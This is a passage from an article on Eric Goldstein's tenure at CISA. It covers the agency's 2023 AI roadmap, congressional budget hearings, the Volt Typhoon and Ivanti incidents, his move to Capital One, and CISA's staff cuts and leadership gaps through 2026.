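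President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and CISA released its first Roadmap for AI on November 14. CISA (2023) based the roadmap on the view that AI raises much the same security problems as earlier software whose makers had left security to customers. The agency divided the work into five "lines of effort".

| Line of effort | Examples of planned work |
|---|---|
| Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work | List the agency's uses of AI; test AI tools for finding flaws in government systems |
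| Assure AI systems | Write guidance on testing them; try out the standard process for reporting flaws on an AI vulnerability |
| Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | Create JCDC.AI, a group within the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative |
| Work with other agencies, other countries and the public | Contribute to national AI policy; promote good security practice abroad |
| Expand AI expertise in the workforce | Recruit specialists; train existing staff |

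The roadmap covers planned activity better than results. CISA proposed to measure its work against malicious AI partly by the number of its publications and meetings, which would not show whether any power plant was safer. It admitted that good measures were hard to find and said it was developing more specific ones.

CISA published the roadmap in its own name. Its announcement, *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), quotes Easterly and Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas, but not Goldstein. When CISA later named Lisa Einstein its first chief AI officer, it said she had led its AI efforts since 2023. Goldstein's division would have had to carry out some of the plan, but that doesn't mean he wrote it.

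The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* followed on November 26. CISA and the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre jointly issued them, and the FBI, the NSA and agencies from countries including Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Japan also signed, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the record of a December 2023 hearing. The voluntary guidelines cover the design, development, deployment, operation and maintenance of AI systems. At the winter summit, Goldstein described the international work as an effort to create a baseline for building and running AI systems "in the safest way possible".

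Goldstein did not testify at the December hearing, but both parties' leaders on the cybersecurity subcommittee liked CISA's approach. Garbarino, by then the chairman, told the hearing that AI is software and that CISA should build it into existing programs. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat, was pleased that the roadmap had not tried "to reinvent the wheel". He also urged colleagues to reject cuts to CISA's budget, because the agency would need people and money to do the work.

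At the summit, Goldstein singled out three tasks that the executive order gave CISA:

- Coordinate risk assessments and guidance for each critical sector with the federal agencies responsible for those sectors.
- Use AI to find vulnerabilities on federal networks faster.
- Provide guidance on "red teaming" AI systems, in which testers look for weaknesses that an adversary might exploit.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. This removed the basis for some of the roadmap's work. The roadmap covered only 2023 and 2024, and the copy on CISA's website now has "ARCHIVE" stamped on its pages. The document is no longer current, but CISA may have continued parts of the work under other names.

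### The "fragile" advantage in 2026

Later evidence supports the word "fragile" more than the word "advantage". Sandra Joyce, who runs threat intelligence at Google, told a House subcommittee on June 4 that criminals had used AI to help find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch yet (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). Her team had confirmed only this case, but she expected that other such exploits were already in use. She warned that attackers "may have the initiative in the short term" and could overwhelm security teams that work at human speed. A North Korean group had sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze exploits, building a larger arsenal than would have been practical without AI.

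Defenders were also benefiting from AI. Google worked with the maker of the flawed product to patch the zero-day before the criminals could use it widely, and its CodeMender tool uses AI to find flaws and write fixes. Google sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in both publicizing the threat and promoting AI defenses. But Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, a group funded by the leading AI companies, told the same hearing that AI agents could now find new vulnerabilities on their own. He said this followed a long-standing trend, so an official in 2023 could reasonably have anticipated it.

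Insecure AI systems, Goldstein's main worry, were only part of the problem. Joyce said the leading models were still highly resistant to direct attack, but hackers were targeting the open-source libraries and connectors around them, much as Lai and Spring had warned. Most of the other attacks she described used AI against ordinary software, a danger that would exist even if every AI system were secure.

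Joyce's main remedy was to have AI agents find flaws and apply patches "at machine speed". This would address Goldstein's complaint that patching is too slow, but it would still rely on patching. It could also help the small organizations he worried about, provided their suppliers ran the agents, since a water utility that struggles to install updates is unlikely to manage AI agents by itself.

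## Congress, Chinese intrusions and departure, 2023–2026

In 2022 Goldstein asked Congress only to fund the president's budget so that his division could continue its work. By the fall of 2023 many House Republicans wanted to cut CISA's budget by a quarter, and he had to explain what the cut would do.

### The hearing of October 25, 2023

Goldstein testified to the House cybersecurity subcommittee alongside Chris DeRusha, the federal chief information security officer. According to the hearing transcript, *Evaluating Federal Cybersecurity Governance* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2024), Swalwell told them that half of the House's Republicans, including the new speaker, had voted for a 25 percent cut the month before. The cut never became law. Garbarino said that everyone on the subcommittee had voted against it. In his written statement, Thompson wrote that some of its supporters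 were "on this panel", though he may have meant the full committee.

When Swalwell asked about the effect of such a cut, Goldstein said it "would be catastrophic". He said CISA would be unable to sustain some core functions of CDM, the network-monitoring program, or of the security services it runs for other agencies. CISA had "reasonable confidence" in its view of the risks to federal agencies, he said, but would lose that view, and adversaries "would unequivocally exploit those gaps".

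Visibility, as Goldstein used the word, meant that CISA could see current data on flaws and unsafe settings at 102 civilian agencies through CDM. It had also put detection tools in 52 of them, and its analysts could search those agencies' computers for intruders directly. In the past, CISA had asked agencies to fill in spreadsheets and sent out teams with their own equipment, which could take weeks. When hackers attacked a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, in mid-2023, CISA could see within minutes how common the program was across agencies. This work has running costs, including continued payment for the 1.2 million detection-tool licenses CISA had bought since 2021.

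Representative Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican who had run public agencies himself, said he had never heard anyone in a bureaucracy describe a cut as anything but catastrophic, and that "sometimes you can sustain some cuts if you look deep enough". He added that he wasn't saying Goldstein was wrong. His objection was reasonable, because any official in Goldstein's position would have resisted the cut, and Goldstein did not say what CISA would drop first or how much it could lose safely. Easterly had given House appropriators a similar warning earlier that year, according to CyberScoop's *CISA budget cuts would be “catastrophic,” official says*.

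Goldstein had better figures than in 2022. Agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of flaws in the KEV catalog, and the share left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent. Exposure to the internet through such flaws had dropped 79 percent in a year. These figures came from CISA and measured patching rather than break-ins. Goldstein's earlier prediction that the new tools would greatly reduce the time needed to detect intrusions was still unproven. DeRusha later wrote to the subcommittee that agencies' detection times varied too much for the average to be a good guide. In a program called SILENTSHIELD, CISA's testers had also broken into one agency's network without warning and kept their access.

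CISA was also changing its network-monitoring tools. It had already built a replacement for the part of EINSTEIN that blocked connections to malicious web domains, and planned to retire that part after fiscal 2024. It also planned to move its analysis to a new Cyber Analytics and Data System. Garbarino and Swalwell sent written questions about the new system's schedule and cost. Goldstein's answers had not arrived when the committee published the transcript.

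### Volt Typhoon

Gimenez also asked whether pipelines and power systems could keep working after hackers got into their computers. Goldstein replied that energy companies had prepared for "black start", which means restoring power after a total outage, and that major pipeline companies had invested in being able to return to manual operation. That May, US agencies had disclosed that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, were inside American critical infrastructure.

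The group is hard to find because it uses very little malicious software. It typically gets in through a flaw in a firewall or other internet-connected device, then steals an administrator's password. After that it logs in as a real employee and uses tools that come with Windows, such as the command line and network management programs, a technique known as "living off the land". Antivirus software scans for harmful files and finds none, so defenders have to notice that a legitimate account is behaving oddly, which requires good logs and knowledge of normal activity. The hackers also routed their traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers in the United States, which made the connections look local.

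CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries described these methods in a joint advisory on May 24, 2023. In a second advisory, on February 7, 2024, the US agencies confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, and reported that the hackers had kept access to some victims for at least five years. They concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or conflict, since many of the targets had little value for spying. China denied involvement. Along with the second advisory, CISA and its partners published a guide to detecting living off the land, and in March they published a shorter guide for executives.

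Goldstein ran the division whose threat hunters looked for Volt Typhoon, and he listed countering the group among his achievements when he left. Easterly gave the best-known testimony on the group, to a House committee on China in January 2024. It is unclear how much Goldstein personally shaped the response.

The hunters removed the hackers from many organizations. In June 2024 Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the team had saved millions of Americans from devastating attacks. That goes further than the evidence, because the hackers had put themselves in a position to attack, but nobody knows whether or when they would have done so. After Goldstein had left, CISA's director wrote in a post, *Strengthening America’s Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats*, that the intrusions found so far were "likely just the tip of the iceberg". She also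 wrote that the hackers mostly exploited known product defects and did not need sophisticated methods, which supports Goldstein's case for products that are secure by design.

### The Ivanti flaws

CISA issued seven emergency directives during Goldstein's tenure, according to Federal News Network. One of the most drastic concerned Ivanti, whose Connect Secure devices let employees reach an office network from outside. On January 10, 2024, before a patch was available, Ivanti disclosed two flaws that hackers were already using together, one to skip the login and the other to run commands on the device.

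On January 19 CISA gave civilian agencies three days to apply a temporary fix. Attackers found ways around it, and on January 31 CISA went well beyond its usual order to install a patch, requiring agencies to disconnect the devices by the end of February 2. An agency could reconnect a device only after resetting it to factory settings, updating the software and replacing the passwords and digital keys stored on it.

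CISA was itself a victim. In March, The Record reported that hackers had entered the agency through Ivanti products and that CISA had taken two systems offline. One held security information about chemical plants. CISA disclosed in June that intruders had been in that system from January 23 to 26, starting the day after its own deadline for the temporary fix. It found no evidence that the intruders had taken data but warned plants and individuals that their information might have been seen. The breach was embarrassing, but it doesn't show that the directive was wrong. It supports Goldstein's own argument about relying on customers to fix things, because even an agency with unusual expertise and early warning could fail to protect a device with a serious defect.

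### The Cyber Safety Review Board

DeRusha told the October hearing that he and Goldstein both sat on the Cyber Safety Review Board. Biden's 2021 executive order had created this panel of officials and industry experts to study major incidents, but the board could not compel testimony.

After reviewing Log4j in 2022, the board reported in August 2023 on Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large companies. They often took over an employee's phone number to receive login codes, so the board urged companies to stop sending codes by text message. Its next report, published in April 2024, covered an intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email. Chinese hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, used it to forge login credentials and read the mail of senior US officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security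 culture was inadequate.

Goldstein was a member when the board took up the Microsoft case, but it is unclear whether he joined in time for the other two. The Microsoft case fit his views closely. The State Department had discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that Microsoft sold as an extra, and Microsoft later agreed with CISA to give customers more logs at no extra charge.

The board stopped work in January 2025, when the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all DHS advisory committees. It never finished its investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese spying campaign against US telephone companies. CISA's threat hunters had earlier found the same hackers on government networks, and CISA says this discovery helped investigators uncover the wider campaign.

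### Leaving CISA

CNN first reported in mid-May 2024 that Goldstein was leaving, according to CyberScoop's *Top CISA official Eric Goldstein to depart agency next month*. CISA confirmed it on May 16, two days after DeRusha announced his own departure. Nextgov/FCW's *Former White House cyber official Jeff Greene to join CISA* (2024) reported that CISA soon said Greene, a former White House cybersecurity official then at the Aspen Institute, would join in early June, but the agency would not confirm that he was Goldstein's replacement. Greene took over on June 13, serving in an acting capacity until CISA formally appointed him.

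Easterly credited Goldstein with helping move the agency toward "data-driven risk reduction" and said that under him CISA had "shifted the balance" toward secure technology. The patching figures and the spread of detection tools support her first claim, at least for federal networks. Her second claim looks generous, because she wrote a year later that insecure design was still a rational choice for businesses. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, called the departure "a big loss for CISA" and told Cybersecurity Dive that Goldstein had helped the agency move beyond its focus on patching.

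Goldstein wrote on LinkedIn that "the organization doubled in size" while he led the Cybersecurity Division, Burgan reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. The division had about 1,100 people before the 2025 cuts (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). If it was about that size when he left, his claim implies that it had roughly 550 at the start of 2021. That is plausible because the division had just received a large amount of new money, but the starting figure is uncertain. The claim is less likely to be true of CISA as a whole, which had around 3,200 employees before the cuts.

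In an exit interview with CyberScoop, *Departing top CISA official reflects on nearly four years in the cyber*, Goldstein said he was proudest of CISA's understanding of risk, its work with industry and the secure-by-design program. He gave the example of CyberSentry, which monitors the networks of infrastructure companies that volunteer for the program. He conceded that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which had its critics, was still maturing.

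He also said work remained on the security of AI and on the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Once CISA finishes the detailed rules, the 2022 law will require infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to the agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Goldstein expected the reports to be "a game changer" because CISA would finally have broad data on attacks, which it could use to help victims and guide spending. Some companies and members of Congress feared the paperwork. At the 2023 hearing, Swalwell had pointed out that a separate proposal would give federal contractors only eight hours to report, and he worried that conflicting deadlines would draw attention away from security. Goldstein defended urgent reporting, arguing that contractors look after Americans' data just as agencies do. CISA proposed its CIRCIA rule in April 2024 and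 missed the October 2025 deadline for completing it.

When asked about lessons, Goldstein recommended humility about forecasting changes in technology and threats. He mentioned how unpredictable the cyber threats from Russia's conflict with Ukraine had been.

### Capital One

On June 30, 2024, Goldstein announced that he had become managing vice president and head of cyber risk at Capital One, where Ozment already headed technology risk. According to Aspen Digital, he leads the organization that measures cyber risk across the company and decides which risks matter most. His responsibilities include suppliers, data protection, security standards, AI risk and work with the board and regulators. Much of this resembles his work at Goldman Sachs, with the addition of AI. He seems to have said little or nothing in public about government policy since the move, which is normal for a bank executive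 in a regulated role.

### CISA since 2025

CISA shrank quickly after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. An employee told Geller that buyouts, early retirements and layoffs had removed about 1,000 people by June, leaving around 2,200. The total is uncertain. Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) reported that DHS was laying off about 176 more people that October, many or all of them apparently at CISA, and that this would be 7 percent of the agency's workforce at the end of May, which implies a workforce of about 2,500. TechRadar's *Most of CISA’s senior leaders are leaving the agency* reported that Matt Hartman, formerly Goldstein's deputy, was among the senior officials who left.

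The White House also proposed a smaller budget for fiscal 2026, and MeriTalk reported the figures. The table compares these cuts with the one Goldstein had warned about.

| Cut | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| House proposal of 2023, budget | | | −25% |
| White House proposal for 2026, budget | | | −17% ($420 million) |
| White House proposal for 2026, positions | 3,732 | 2,649 | −29% |
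| CISA staff by June 2025 | about 3,200 | about 2,200 | −31% |
| Cybersecurity Division staff by June 2025 | about 1,100 | 800–850 | −23% to −27% |

Goldstein's old division therefore lost about a quarter of its staff, although he had been talking about a quarter of the funding. Other parts of CISA faced deeper cuts. The White House wanted to cut the division that handles relations with outside organizations from 200 positions to 53, according to Federal News Network (2025), whereas most of the planned reductions in cybersecurity came from vacant posts and voluntary departures.

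The agency has also gone without a Senate-confirmed director for all of Trump's second term. Sean Plankey, an earlier nominee, withdrew in 2026 after months of delay, and Nick Andersen, who had held Goldstein's old post, has been acting director since February (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses while denying Jan. 6*). On November 9 Trump chose Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir. He too might face resistance, according to *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA* (Starks, 2026). At his hearing ten days later, LoSapio gave few details about staffing or priorities and denied that the Capitol had come under attack on January 6, 2021 (Geller, 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to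 place holds on the nomination, which can delay a vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

The clearest damage is to CISA's partnerships. Almost everyone in the division for outside relations has lost their job, and CISA has cut funding for a center that helps state and local governments with cybersecurity, according to ASIS International's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes*. Bhakta (2026) reported in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that lawmakers and former officials were questioning in June 2026 whether the agency could still fully carry out its mission. Their doubts deserve weight, though they are judgments rather than measurements.

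There is much less evidence for the harm Goldstein predicted, that CISA would lose the ability to monitor federal networks and adversaries would take advantage. The agency still runs the KEV catalog, and in 2026 it gave agencies stricter deadlines, which would make little sense if it couldn't tell whether they were patching. No known intrusion into a federal agency clearly resulted from the cuts. That is only mildly reassuring, because a less watchful CISA would also be slower to find one, and the SolarWinds hackers stayed hidden for months while the agency was growing. Current figures on how many agencies still send CISA data and how fast they detect intruders would be better evidence. LoSapio told senators he would find the gaps the cuts had left and report back, but he has to be confirmed first.
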